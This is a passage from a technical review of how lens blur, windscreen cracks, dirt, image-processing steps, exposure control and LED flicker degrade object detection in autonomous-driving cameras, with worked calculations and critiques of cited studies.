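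*Efficient Statistical Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a later book chapter by the same group (Yu, Shi and colleagues), describes the same approach and adds a faster way to sample rare failures. The chapter cites BSIM4, a standard transistor model from the University of California, Berkeley, as well as a study of how cosmic radiation ages image sensors and the hot-pixel formula by Chapman and colleagues. It also cites Belgian and German collections of traffic-sign images and the 2001 detector by Paul Viola and Michael Jones. These references suggest what the group's models drew on, and together they would cover both the transistors and the pixels, but a citation does not prove that a formula was used in the simulation.

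Soon after the original study, Yu and Li reported detection results for simulated heat in slides on their learned image generator. They used 164,000 high-temperature images from a physical model as a reference for the generator. The detector was a cascade of three classifiers, each of which rejects image patches that do not look like a stop sign and passes the rest on. They had trained it only on images from ordinary conditions.

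On the hot images, the three stages kept 97.5%, 97.5% and 98.5% of the stop signs that reached them. The product of these rates is 93.6%, so the detector missed about one sign in sixteen. It wrongly accepted about 5.5 of every 10,000 patches that contained no sign. The slides don't give the temperature or the equivalent rates at room temperature, so it isn't clear how many signs the detector missed because of heat. Cascades of this kind are much simpler than the neural networks in current vehicles, which may react differently to noise.

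*Accelerating self-driving car innovation* (Allf, 2018), a Duke University article, makes the stronger claim that the system struggled to identify stop signs in images simulating the effects of heat and aged circuits. However, it attributes these images to the learned generator, while the 2017 study used circuit models. The article seems to have merged two papers and gives no numbers, so it is weak evidence for either paper.

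The slides also show "actual" high-temperature images next to the generated ones, but according to the description of the experiment, the high-temperature set came from physical modelling, not from a heated camera. The 93.6% is therefore only as reliable as the model of how heat affects a sensor. Checking that model would require pointing a camera in a climate chamber at real stop signs.

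## How are lenses, windscreens and damaged glass modelled?

Light from the street passes through the windscreen and the lens before it reaches a pixel, and both redirect some of it to the wrong place. A design-based model has to compute this optical error first, because the sensor adds noise to the image they produce.

### Blurring a street with a point spread function

A lens replaces each point of the scene with a copy of its PSF, scaled to the brightness of that point. The image is the sum of all the copies:

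I(x, y) = Σ PSF(u, v) × S(x − u, y − v).

S is the perfectly sharp image, and the sum, which is a convolution, runs over all offsets u and v that the PSF covers. The PSF's values add up to 1, so blurring redistributes light without changing the total amount. The simplest approximation of a real PSF is a Gaussian, a round, bell-shaped spot whose width depends only on its standard deviation σ.

A camera with a focal length of 6 mm and pixels 3 micrometres wide has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. An object's size in the image, in pixels, is its real size times 2,000, divided by its distance. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide covers 34 by 10 pixels at 100 m and 136 by 40 pixels at 25 m. The table shows the effect of a Gaussian blur with σ = 3 pixels on this pedestrian, modelled as a plain rectangle on a plain background.

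| | At 100 m | At 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| Size in pixels | 34 × 10 | 136 × 40 |
| Width of a blurred edge (10% to 90% of the contrast) | 7.7 pixels | 7.7 pixels |
| Contrast left at the centre of the body | 90% | 100% |
| Contrast left at the centre of a single leg 15 cm wide | 38% | 95% |
| Contrast that stays inside the true outline | 71% | 92% |

The distant pedestrian is still visible, but as a smooth blob with no distinct legs and an uncertain outline. If a detector drew its box around everything with at least 10% of the original contrast, the box would grow by 3.8 pixels on each side. Its IoU with the true box would be 0.46 at 100 m and 0.79 at 25 m, so with a threshold of 0.5 the distant pedestrian would count as missed even though the detector had responded to the right patch. Real networks don't draw boxes this way, and they can learn to allow for blur, but the same lens error leaves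 much less usable detail in a distant pedestrian than in a near one.

### Why one blur is not enough

A real PSF changes with position, colour and distance, so a single Gaussian for the whole frame is easy to compute but inaccurate. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (Jakab, Deegan and colleagues, 2024) shows a simulated fisheye lens whose PSF is nearly Gaussian in the centre of the image and strongly lopsided at the edge. Light reaches the edge at a steep angle, which causes coma (a point becomes a small comet) and astigmatism (lines in different directions come into focus at different depths). Both depend on the curvatures and spacing of the lens elements.

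Defocus depends on the distance between lens and sensor. If the sensor is displaced by Δz from the plane of best focus, a point becomes a disc of diameter Δz / N, where N is the f-number (the focal length divided by the aperture diameter). At f/2, a displacement of 72 micrometres gives a disc 36 micrometres (12 pixels) wide, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. A displacement of less than a tenth of a millimetre is therefore enough to produce the blur in the pedestrian example.

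A smaller aperture reduces defocus, but it admits less light and increases diffraction, which spreads green light over about 2.7 micrometres at f/2 and 10.7 at f/8. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) tests how the aperture's size and shape affect how well networks read speed signs, detect traffic signs and recognise the state of traffic lights. It simulates each aperture by applying the corresponding point spread function to synthetic scenes.

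For a lens focused at infinity, the blur disc of a nearer object has a diameter of aperture width × focal length / distance. In the example camera, which has a 3 mm aperture, the disc is 0.7 micrometres (a quarter of a pixel) wide for an object at 25 m and 6 pixels wide for one at 1 m. Defocus therefore hardly affects traffic but strongly blurs anything stuck to the windscreen.

Chromatic aberration occurs because glass bends blue light more than red. The colours focus at different depths or form images of different sizes, which puts coloured fringes on edges. If the red image is 0.1% larger than the blue one, the red and blue copies of an edge 1,000 pixels from the image centre are one pixel apart. Designers limit the effect by combining types of glass with different dispersion (how much the bending varies with wavelength). A simulation reproduces it by using a separate PSF for each colour.

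Vignetting, the darkening towards the corners, depends on the field angle θ, measured from the lens axis, and on how much oblique light the lens mount and elements block. In a simple lens, brightness falls with the fourth power of cos θ, to 56% at 30 degrees, so the corners of a night image are also noisier. Distortion depends on the lens's projection. An ordinary lens places a point at f × tan θ from the centre, where f is the focal length, while a common fisheye design uses f × θ. Distortion moves objects, so a program that adds it to a labelled image has to move the bounding boxes too.

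Flare comes from light that reflects between glass surfaces, and the designer controls it mainly through coatings. An uncoated surface reflects about 4% of the light, so 0.16% is left after two reflections. If that light forms a ghost image 100 times the area of the lamp, the ghost is 0.0016% as bright as the lamp. With a lamp 100,000 times as bright as the road, the ghost would be 1.6 times as bright as the road. Coatings that reduce each reflection to 0.5% make the ghost 64 times fainter. Flare is hard to add to finished images because they rarely preserve the true brightness of lamps.

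Côté, Mannan and colleagues (2022) combine several of these effects in *The Differentiable Lens*. Their program traces about 645,000 rays through the lens, one for each combination of 21 field angles, 15 wavelengths and 2,048 points of the aperture. It calculates the PSFs from where the rays land. The program then divides the image into 9 by 9 patches, convolves each with its own PSF and blends the overlaps. Finally, it multiplies the image by a brightness map for vignetting and warps it for distortion. They treat every object as infinitely distant, which is reasonable on a road.

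A neural network can replace the ray tracing. The fisheye survey describes one by Wittpahl and colleagues that predicts the PSF of a 60-degree camera from the defocus and the position in the image. However, they applied the network to photographs that already contained blur from the camera's lens. With Gaussian blurs, one can correct for this because variances add, so an image with a blur of σ = 1 pixel needs a further blur of σ = √(9 − 1), or 2.8 pixels, to reach σ = 3. With real PSFs, the program first has to undo the original blur, which nobody has measured for most public datasets.

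### SOLAS, from a lens prescription to a degraded image

*SOLAS* (Jakab, Barthel and colleagues, 2025) avoids the double blur by starting from synthetic images. Its lens is a doublet, two pieces of glass joined together. The front element is 6 mm of BK7 glass and the rear element is 3 mm of F2 glass. The three surfaces have radii of curvature of 92.8, −30.7 and −78.2 mm. An aperture 5 mm wide is 57.4 mm behind the glass, and the image plane is 39.5 mm behind the aperture.

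The open-source program KrakenOS traces rays through this lens at angles of up to 2 degrees from the axis, at one red, one green and one blue wavelength. For each colour it produces a grid of PSFs, each 160 by 160 pixels. The group convolved the grids with two rendered fisheye images of 1,280 by 960 pixels, one from each of the SynWoodscape and Parallel Domain Woodscape datasets. They tried a coarse grid of 8 by 6 PSFs and a fine grid of 32 by 24, where each PSF applies to a region of 40 by 40 pixels. The fine grid gave a smoother transition from centre to edge.

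To check the PSFs, they built the same doublet in Zemax OpticStudio, a standard commercial program. The root-mean-square difference was about 0.02 in most cases and 0.042 for blue light in the centre. The two programs' results largely agree, but neither was compared with a physical lens.

They also measured sharpness as MTF50, the number of cycles per pixel at which a striped pattern keeps half its contrast. It stayed the same in the centre of the image. In the middle zone and at the edge it started at about 0.2, and fell by 0.057 and 0.086 respectively. For a Gaussian PSF, the drop at the edge would correspond to σ rising from about 0.9 to 1.6 pixels, which is much milder than the blur in the pedestrian example.

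The group did not run a detector, and they call the degradation itself "not realistic" because the fisheye images and the doublet belong to different lenses. The mismatch is large, since the doublet's curvatures imply a focal length of about 100 mm and the program stretches PSFs from a field four degrees wide across a fisheye image. *SOLAS* therefore demonstrates a method, but its images cannot be used to judge how a production camera would perform.

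### What lens blur does to perception

The follow-up, *SOLAS 1.1* (Jakab, Herrera Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), uses wide-angle lenses and does test detectors. It simulates two lenses, with fields of view of 100 and 150 degrees, and assigns each to suitable images from two recorded and two rendered datasets. Nine focus settings, up to 100 micrometres either side of the nominal position, represent the variation in focus that manufacturing tolerances cause between cameras of the same model.

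Detection worsened as defocus increased. Align DETR had the best scores at nominal focus and remained robust up to about 20 micrometres of defocus. At 100 micrometres, YOLOv11x outperformed it by 1.5 to 12.2% in mean AP, depending on the dataset, so a ranking of detectors on sharp images may not hold for a badly focused camera. Adding defocused images to Align DETR's training data recovered the loss, although the test images came from the same kind of simulation as the added images.

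Loss of sharpness alone is a poor predictor of how much a network's accuracy will fall. In *Optical Simulation & Image Quality for Automotive Semantic Segmentation*, Jakab, Herrera Vázquez and colleagues applied the method to networks that label every pixel. The table gives the mean IoU over all classes for the most robust network on each kind of lens.

| Dataset | Network | Drop in sharpness | Drop in mean IoU |
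|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Segformer | 20.5% | 0.37% |
| Virtual KITTI 2.0 | Segformer | 44.66% | 37.42% |
| Woodscape | PIDNet | 53.45% | 8.55% |
| Parallel Domain Woodscape | PIDNet | 34.46% | 7.28% |

Woodscape lost more sharpness than Virtual KITTI but less than a quarter as much accuracy. The two differ in their networks, lenses and street scenes, so the table does not show why. It does show that no single sharpness limit would suit every system.

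Molloy, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, reached a similar conclusion with a new set of RAW images. They tested six detectors on pedestrians and cars up to 100 m away at several levels of lens defocus. Blur affected the detection of small objects disproportionately, and some detectors tolerated it better than others. The relationship between blur and detection was more complicated than earlier studies had found, which they attribute to chromatic aberration, astigmatism and field curvature. A lens with field curvature focuses on a curved surface, but the sensor is flat, so moving the sensor can blur the centre of the image and sharpen the edge.

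A blurrier lens can give better detection. Côté and colleagues optimised a two-element lens together with its detector and compared it with a conventional design. The optimised lens had an average spot size of 136 micrometres, up from 80, yet AP on the driving dataset BDD100K rose from 30.3% to 32.0%. The optimised lens is better where most road users appear in the image and worse near the corners.

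### Windscreens, dirt and drops

Small variations in the thickness and curvature of a windscreen make it act as a weak, irregular lens. Engineers describe such errors by the wavefront, the surface on which light from one point is in step. They write its deviation W from the ideal shape as a sum of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials:

W(ρ, φ) = c₁Z₁(ρ, φ) + c₂Z₂(ρ, φ) + …

Here ρ and φ are the distance and direction from the centre of the aperture, and each coefficient c gives the strength of one shape. Defocus is bowl-shaped (2ρ² − 1) and astigmatism is saddle-shaped (ρ² cos 2φ). A Fourier transform turns the wavefront into a PSF, so a few coefficients can generate a range of realistic blurs.

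Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025) built two test sets this way in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*. OpticsBench varies one aberration at a time, and LensCorruptions combines aberrations to match 100 real lenses. Pretrained networks varied considerably in performance across both sets, which supports their objection to modelling all blur with one simple kernel.

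For windscreens, *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) uses the Zernike coefficients of the camera and windscreen together to correct a network's confidence. It lists ageing, windscreen heating, sunlight and stone chips among the possible causes of aberration. The correction extends temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. In a two-class case, a score of 2 gives 88% confidence with T = 1 and 73% with T = 2. Here T depends on the scores and the estimated aberrations, so the network's confidence can fall when the view is poor. The rest of the system can use the lower confidence as a warning, although the lost detail isn't restored. The paper also proposes learning to predict the assembled system's coefficients from those of the separate camera and windscreen, so that suppliers could test each part on its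 own.

Such detail seems necessary. The fisheye survey cites work by Wolf and colleagues showing that MTF and refractive power, two common measures of optical quality, are not enough to assess windscreens in front of cameras that feed neural networks.

Dirt needs a different calculation because it blocks light. An opaque speck half a millimetre wide on the windscreen, 50 mm in front of the example camera, is out of focus because the lens is focused far away. It blurs into a disc about 120 pixels wide and removes only about 3% of the light there, whereas in perfect focus it would be a black dot 20 pixels wide. Pasting a sharp black dot onto the image would therefore be wrong. A speck on the sensor, a known production defect, casts a small, sharp shadow.

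A water drop acts as a lens, bending light from another part of the street into the camera. A program can trace rays through the drop's curved surface, using water's refractive index of 1.33, and blur the result according to the drop's distance from the camera lens. Many overlapping drops reduce contrast over large areas of the image.

### Cracks in the glass

Cracks block, reflect and bend light, and their shape depends on how the glass broke. For *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari (2026) first photographed a parked vehicle through broken tempered glass. They then drove with a camera next to a coin-sized windscreen crack and ran the detector YOLOv8 on the video. YOLOv8 missed some vehicles and reported others that didn't exist. In one image, its confidence score for a real car rose from 0.75 to 0.92, apparently because the crack added a clear edge.

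The simulation scatters 10,000 points over a virtual pane and joins them into a mesh of triangles. A blow strikes a random point in a random direction. Each neighbouring point receives the stress multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the connecting edge and a reference direction. The crack advances where stress is greatest and stops when the stress falls below a threshold. A minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the highly stressed points, removes redundant branches. The program then computes how brightly each crack reflects light, blurs the pattern and lays it over a road image. The whole process takes about 1.6 seconds.

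The force (500) and threshold (300) are in unspecified "units", so the model can't be used to predict the effect of a stone hitting at 100 km/h. The reflection equations also omit light refracted through a crack. One of the two rendering modes shows a sharp crack in front of a blurred street, but a vehicle camera focused on the distance would not record such an image.

The first version of the work, *Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples* (2024), also contained a neural emulator, which imitates the simulation with neural networks and was left out of the final version. One network was trained on 10,000 simulated cracks to estimate physical parameters, such as the force and point of impact, from an image. A second network generated new crack patterns and was penalised whenever the first network's estimates fell outside the permitted range. The emulator's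 images had low resolution and resembled real cracks less than the simulated ones did.

The table gives AP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The "photographed" cracks come from 65 stock pictures, which the group shifted, flipped and cropped to make 10,000.

| Dataset and detector | Class | Clean | Photographed | Simulated | Emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 25.6 | 69.7 | 17.8 | 83.1 |
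| | Truck | 12.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 33.3 |
| | Car | 59.0 | 50.7 | 57.7 | 44.5 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Pedestrian | 66.5 | 54.3 | 26.0 | – |
| | Truck | 62.0 | 52.8 | 52.0 | – |
| | Car | 80.4 | 70.1 | 56.8 | – |

On BDD100K, scores fall for every class, but simulated cracks lower the pedestrian score by 41 points and photographed cracks by only 12. For cars on KITTI, simulated cracks lower the score by about 1 point and photographed cracks by about 8. The simulation can clearly provoke failures, but it doesn't predict how much photographed cracks lower the score.

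The KITTI pedestrian results are even stranger, because cracks appear to help the detector. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to the edges that cracks add, as with the car in their video. The scoring may also explain it, because they count only objects that lie under a crack. Different crack patterns therefore select different objects, and a few easy ones could raise AP a lot. In the first version of the paper, the emulated result for trucks is 33.33% at all three overlap thresholds, which suggests that the sample contained very few trucks. At the two stricter thresholds, 0.5 and 0.75, the other KITTI figures are identical in both versions, even though the first used 100,000 points, twice the force and simpler rendering.

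To test realism, the group compared the distributions of real and simulated crack images by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.36, compared with 2.43 between KITTI's street images and a set of cat photographs. The cat photographs are a weak control, and the BDD100K results show that crack patterns can be similar by this measure and still affect a detector very differently.

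## What do exposure control and image processing change?

The ISP processes blur from the glass and noise from the sensor before they reach the detector. This processing can remove a fault, spread it over neighbouring pixels or add a new one. Exposure control acts earlier and sets how much light, motion blur and noise each image contains.

### What each processing step can hide or create

Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues (2019) note in *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* that ISPs apply their operations in different orders. Most begin by subtracting the black level, the constant offset in the RAW values. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes measures 12 digital steps above the offset and the road behind measures 6. If the camera overestimates its dark signal and subtracts 15 steps too many, both values become zero and the pedestrian disappears. If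 it subtracts too little, a grey haze covers the dark areas.

Defect correction compares each pixel with its nearest neighbours of the same colour and replaces any value that differs too much from theirs. It hides most isolated hot pixels, but can miss two neighbouring ones of the same colour because neither stands out from the other. It can also delete a real light. Red pixels on a Bayer sensor are two rows and two columns apart, so a red lamp two pixels wide in the image may cover only one of them. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a lamp 20 cm across is two pixels wide at 200 m. Lens blur usually prevents the deletion by spreading some of the lamp's light onto other red pixels.

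Colour reconstruction (demosaicing) can produce zigzag outlines and false colours at sharp edges and in fine patterns. According to Yahiaoui and colleagues, the zigzags can also cause errors in programs that track motion between frames.

Denoising averages neighbouring pixels, usually in a way that partly protects strong edges. A bilateral filter, for example, gives little weight to neighbours whose brightness differs greatly from that of the pixel being filtered. It therefore preserves the outline of a brightly lit pedestrian but may erase the outline of a pedestrian in shadow, whose contrast with the background is no larger than the noise.

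White balance multiplies red, green and blue by separate gains so that grey objects look grey. A red gain of 2 doubles the noise in the red values. Wrong gains can make it hard to tell yellow lane markings from white ones under orange sodium lamps. Correcting vignetting also amplifies noise. Where the lens passes only 56% of the light, the ISP multiplies the signal by about 1.8, which makes the corner as bright as the centre but with about a third more photon noise than the centre.

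Tone mapping brightens shadows and reduces contrast in highlights. With an exponent of 1/2.2, a rise from 1% to 2% of the maximum light increases an 8-bit pixel value by about 12, while a rise from 90% to 91% increases it by about one. Tone mapping therefore amplifies noise as well as detail in the shadows, and pale markings on a sunlit sign can merge with their background.

Sharpening exaggerates the difference between a pixel and its surroundings, which amplifies noise as well as edges. For example, averaging each value in the edge 50, 50, 150, 150 with its two neighbours gives 50, 83, 117, 150. Adding half of the difference between the original and averaged values back to the original gives 50, 33, 167, 150. The edge now has a dark line on one side and a bright line on the other, which a detector may treat as extra edges.

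Lossy compression is usually the last processing step. It discards fine detail and can leave visible seams between its 8×8-pixel blocks. A seam can run through a distant pedestrian who is ten pixels wide in the image.

### Inserting an error at the right stage

A simulated fault has to enter the imaging chain where the real one would, because each step changes the result of the one before. For example, bilinear colour reconstruction, which averages the nearest pixels of each colour, spreads the excess signal of one hot red pixel over a patch of three by three pixels, with a weight of 1 in the centre, 1/2 at the sides and 1/4 at the corners. A hot green pixel makes a smaller, cross-shaped patch, with a weight of 1 in the centre and 1/4 at each of its four direct neighbours.

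Tone mapping then makes the red patch more conspicuous. On a black background, with an exponent of 1/2.2, the weights 1/2 and 1/4 become 0.73 and 0.53, so even the corners of the patch have more than half the brightness of its centre. But if defect correction runs before colour reconstruction and detects the defective pixel, no patch appears. A program that paints a bright dot onto the finished image reproduces neither the patch nor its removal.

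Interpolating the missing colours also changes random noise. If the red pixels have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the reconstructed red value has noise of σ at a red pixel, 0.71σ halfway between two red pixels and 0.5σ in the middle of four. Neighbouring values also share part of their noise, because the program calculates them from some of the same pixels. Noise added independently to every pixel of the finished image has neither property, and it is added after any denoising.

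The program has to apply blur even earlier, while the image still contains the true brightness of lamps. Suppose a lamp fills one pixel with 100 times as much light as the pixel can record, and defocus spreads that light evenly over 100 pixels. All 100 reach saturation. If the program clips the lamp to the maximum first and blurs it afterwards, each of the 100 pixels receives only 1% of the maximum, and glare that might have hidden a pedestrian becomes faint.

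### Exposure time, gain and motion

Many cameras set their exposure from the average brightness of the last image. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, describe a simple controller that aims for half the maximum value. For an 8-bit image it computes

127.5 / (mean brightness)

and multiplies both the exposure time and the gain by the square root of the result. If the mean is 32, the ratio is about 4, so exposure time and gain both double.

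This controller reacts slowly when a car leaves a tunnel for a street 100 times as bright. The image turns white, but its mean cannot exceed 255, so the controller can at most halve the overall exposure each frame. It needs about seven frames to recover. At 30 frames per second and 108 km/h, the car travels 7 m in that time. Commercial controllers may react faster, but a simulation that gives every frame the ideal exposure would not produce these overexposed frames.

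Average brightness can also be a poor guide to exposure when the light is steady. A low sun behind a pedestrian raises the average, so the controller shortens the exposure and the pedestrian becomes a black shape. The best exposure depends on the task. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that an image too dark for finding people in shadow may be better for detecting headlamps.

A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects more. A cyclist who crosses the road at 5 m/s, 20 m from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, moves across the image at 500 pixels per second. A 20 ms exposure therefore smears the cyclist over 10 pixels, and a 5 ms exposure over 2.5 pixels. In the dark, however, the shorter exposure lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). A pixel that would have collected 100 photoelectrons in 20 ms collects 25 in 5 ms, and with a read noise of 2 electrons its SNR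 falls from 9.8 to 4.6. A fourfold gain restores the brightness but not the SNR.

When the car turns at 20 degrees per second, the middle of the image shifts by about 700 pixels per second, whatever the distance, so a 20 ms exposure blurs everything there by 14 pixels. A rolling shutter also distorts the image because it reads the lines one after another. If readout of the full image also takes 20 ms, a lamp post as tall as the image leans by 14 pixels. Shortening the exposure reduces the blur but not the lean, which depends on readout time.

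### When a traffic light is off in the image

Many LED lamps switch on and off too quickly for people to notice, but a camera can capture the flicker. Deegan's *LED flicker* defines the effect as a lamp that flickers in the image while looking constant to a person. The effect is particularly serious for traffic lights. TIER IV's developer's guide, *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*, notes that recognising them requires colour, which lidar and radar do not provide.

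Consider a signal that pulses 90 times a second and is on for 10% of the time. One cycle lasts 11.1 ms, with 1.1 ms of light and 10 ms of darkness. In bright daylight the camera might expose for only 1 ms. The exposure catches no light if it starts during the first 9 ms of the dark interval, and the probability of that is 9 / 11.1, or 81%. In general, for a pulse rate f, an exposure time t and a share D of time with the lamp on,

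P(no light) = 1 − D − f × t,

or zero if the result is negative. An exposure of 10 ms or more always catches some light.

Whether a camera misses the lamp in one frame affects whether it misses it in the next. At exactly 30 frames per second, three full cycles of a 90-pulse-per-second signal pass between frames, so a camera that misses the pulse once keeps missing it. At 91 pulses per second, the timing drifts, and the lamp is repeatedly dark for about 24 frames and then visible for 6. A simulation that draws a new random phase for every frame would put the chance of missing the lamp ten times in a row at 12%, but with the 90-pulse signal the true chance is 81%, the same as for a single frame.

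Pulsed light and a rolling shutter together produce stripes. *Visible Light Communication using Led-Based AR Markers for Robot Localization* gives the width of a stripe, in lines, as n / (2fT) for a lamp that pulses f times a second and is on half the time. Here n is the number of lines, and T must be the time it takes to read them all for the formula to make sense, although the paper describes it as the exposure time. If 1,000 lines are read in 20 ms and the lamp pulses 90 times a second, each stripe is about 280 lines wide. A distant traffic light covers only a few lines, so it usually appears either on or off. The stripes are more likely to show on large surfaces that the lamp illuminates. Displays made of many LEDs can also show them, and *RIFLE* (2025), which studies phone photographs of such displays, finds that they are usually straight grey bands.

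*A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics* (Deegan, 2022) describes three measures for laboratory tests: the strength of the brightness variation, the camera's ability to distinguish the lamp from its background, and the camera's ability to suppress the flicker. The second seems closest to what a traffic-light detector needs. Changing the lamps would also help. *What the Flicker Is Going on Here?* (Miller and Irvin, 2024) proposes much higher pulse rates for vehicle lighting to protect human health and comfort. At 1,000 pulses a second, even a 1 ms exposure would always catch some light.

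### Merging several exposures

A high-dynamic-range sensor often takes a long and a short exposure and merges them. A simple merge uses the long exposure wherever it has not saturated, and elsewhere uses the short exposure multiplied by the ratio of the exposure times. With exposures of 16 ms and 1 ms, the merged image can record light 16 times as bright as the long exposure can alone.

Merging a long and a short exposure leaves a visible change in noise. If a pixel saturates at 10,000 electrons, the long exposure reaches an SNR of 100 just below that limit. For slightly brighter light, the sensor must use the short exposure, which collects only 625 electrons and has an SNR of 25. Noise therefore rises fourfold partway across a smoothly lit wall or sky. A virtual camera that adds one noise formula to the merged image would not reproduce this step.

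Changes between the exposures cause further errors. A fast car can appear twice. A pulsed traffic light can saturate the long exposure and be dark in the short one, and the simple scheme then replaces a bright lamp with a black spot. Sensors with a small, less sensitive element in each pixel can avoid this because that element can collect light long enough to catch a pulse without saturating. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) shows related effects on a real driving camera, where deliberately pulsed light caused glare, local saturation and a dark horizontal band.

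### Measuring the effect on detectors

Wu and Tsotsos (2017), in *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*, photographed five kinds of object, such as bicycles and bottles, under seven light levels. They used all 64 combinations of eight exposure times and eight gains, which gave 2,240 images. Each of the four detectors worked with only some of the 64 settings at a given light level, and the best settings differed between detectors.

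They then chose the camera settings from a table of each detector's past results instead of from average brightness. Mean AP rose from 48 to 57% for one older detector and from 38 to 51% for another. For the two neural networks, it rose from 63 to 69% with SPP-net and fell from 61 to 60% with R-CNN. The paper's text lists R-CNN among the clear improvements, but its table shows this slight drop. The exposure times were about 3 ms apart, so we can learn little from the experiment about the very short exposures that cameras use in sunlight.

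Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, looked for an explanation in the training data. In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, they found that only 12% of the training images with recorded camera settings were taken in low light. Four detectors trained on COCO gave erratic results for rare combinations of exposure and ISO setting. The group acknowledges that some of those combinations had few test images. Their shortest exposure category also extended to an eighth of a second, which is too long for a camera on a moving car.

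Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson (2017) changed the processing but not the exposure in *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*. They wanted to save energy by switching off unnecessary ISP steps, so they converted finished images back to approximate RAW data and processed them again with chosen steps missing. For seven of eight vision programs, only colour reconstruction and the tone curve mattered much. When only those two steps were kept, the error of one image classifier rose from 6.3% to 7.2%.

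Buckler and colleagues retrained their neural networks for each new kind of image, so their result does not mean a car can safely lose its other ISP steps. A network in a vehicle is not retrained when a step fails or a software update changes that step.

Yahiaoui and colleagues kept their pedestrian detector fixed and varied the sharpness and contrast of fisheye video. The table shows some results from 20 videos. CLAHE increases contrast separately in each part of the image, up to a chosen limit.

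| Processing | Pedestrians found | False alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4% | 0.100 |
| Strong sharpening (Laplacian filter) | 88.8% | 0.118 |
| Gentler sharpening (unsharp mask) | 71.2 to 72.8% | 0.090 to 0.095 |
| CLAHE, low limit | 81.0 to 84.4% | 0.098 to 0.110 |
| CLAHE, very high limit | 64.5 to 69.0% | 0.022 to 0.042 |

The strongly sharpened images looked worse to people, with more noise and haloes, but the detector found more pedestrians in them. This improvement may not carry over to other systems. In a larger test on 93 videos, the best compromise between sharpening and contrast raised the share of pedestrians found from 79% to only 81%, with slightly more false alarms. An ISP had also already processed the videos, so the filters altered its output instead of replacing one of its steps.

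*Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* (Molloy, Deegan and colleagues, 2023) avoided that weakness by starting from 580 true RAW images with 8,156 labelled cars, people and bicycles. The study varied eight steps of a software ISP and ran 14 detectors without retraining them. Small deviations from the default settings did little harm. Larger deviations in contrast did the most harm, followed by those in sharpening and denoising, and detection of small objects suffered first. The choice of colour reconstruction method mattered least. This is compatible with Buckler's result because Molloy and colleagues swapped one method for another, whereas Buckler and colleagues omitted the step.

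In their tests, stronger denoising increased the AP lost to missed objects, which they calculated as the points AP would gain if the detector had missed none. From the weakest to the strongest denoising, this loss grew from 17.8 to 21 points for a YOLOv5 detector and from 24.7 to 39.7 for Faster R-CNN. The average confidence of the remaining detections rose, probably because the difficult objects had dropped out, so a monitor that checks only for falling confidence would miss this failure. All the images came from daylight, with the cameras at their least noisy setting, so denoising had little noise to remove and could hardly have helped. The balance of benefit and harm may be different at night.

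### Detecting objects in RAW data

If the ISP can discard useful information, a detector might do better without the ISP. *RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares three inputs to a detector: RAW values, images from an ordinary ISP, and RAW values adjusted by a small network that is trained together with the detector. The network uses the image's brightness distribution to set a tone curve for each colour, then corrects colours locally.

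The table gives AP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5. ResNet-50 and the newer Swin Transformer are alternative backbones. The backbone is the part of a detector that extracts features from the image.

| Test images | ResNet-50: RAW | Ordinary ISP | RAWild | Swin: RAW | Ordinary ISP | RAWild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCALRAW, darkened (12-bit) | 76.7 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 55.2 | 85.8 | 90.8 |
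| LOD, low light (16-bit) | 57.1 | 58.8 | 69.1 | 52.8 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| ROD (24-bit) | 30.4 | 41.8 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 48.9 | 51.9 |
| AODRAW, varied conditions (14-bit) | 23.0 | 32.4 | 36.2 | 12.4 | 34.3 | 43.9 |

Unprocessed RAW data gives the worst result in every row, so removing the ISP without replacing it is a bad idea, at least for detectors that start from standard pretrained weights. The learned adjustment beats the ordinary ISP in every row, but its lead varies widely. On LOD, the lead is ten points with ResNet-50 but close to zero with the Swin Transformer.

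RAW detectors are also sensitive to the camera. When Liu and colleagues changed the colour of the light, the exposure or the number of bits from the training conditions, the accuracy of a detector that used RAW values directly fell sharply. They therefore built a simulator that turns one camera's RAW images into plausible images from another. It multiplies the exposure by a factor of 1/8 to 8, varies the colour temperature of the light from 2,500 to 20,000 kelvin, and draws colour sensitivities from a model of 28 real cameras. It also lets colours leak into one another by up to 5%, shifts the black level by up to 2% and rounds the result to between 10 and 16 bits.

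These variations are useful for training, but they make weak corner cases. The simulator treats every pixel separately and adds no photon or read noise, so an image dimmed to an eighth of its brightness is much less noisy than a real exposure in that light. Its saturation curve is also gentler than that of most sensors, which respond almost linearly until they clip. In the simulator, the maximum input produces about 76 to 80% of the maximum output.

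### Designing the camera and its exposure control together

In *JOCA*, Yan and colleagues optimise the camera hardware, exposure control and detector together. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs found so far, chooses an image sensor from a catalogue. A neural network sets the exposure time and gain for each frame. Training this network on blurred images is difficult because the motion-blur simulation provides no gradient, which is normally used to adjust a network's parameters. The program therefore tries small random changes to exposure and gain, and trains the network towards the values that work best.

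The group tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA and on recorded images from the Waymo Open Dataset. The table gives mean AP in percent on the Waymo images, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

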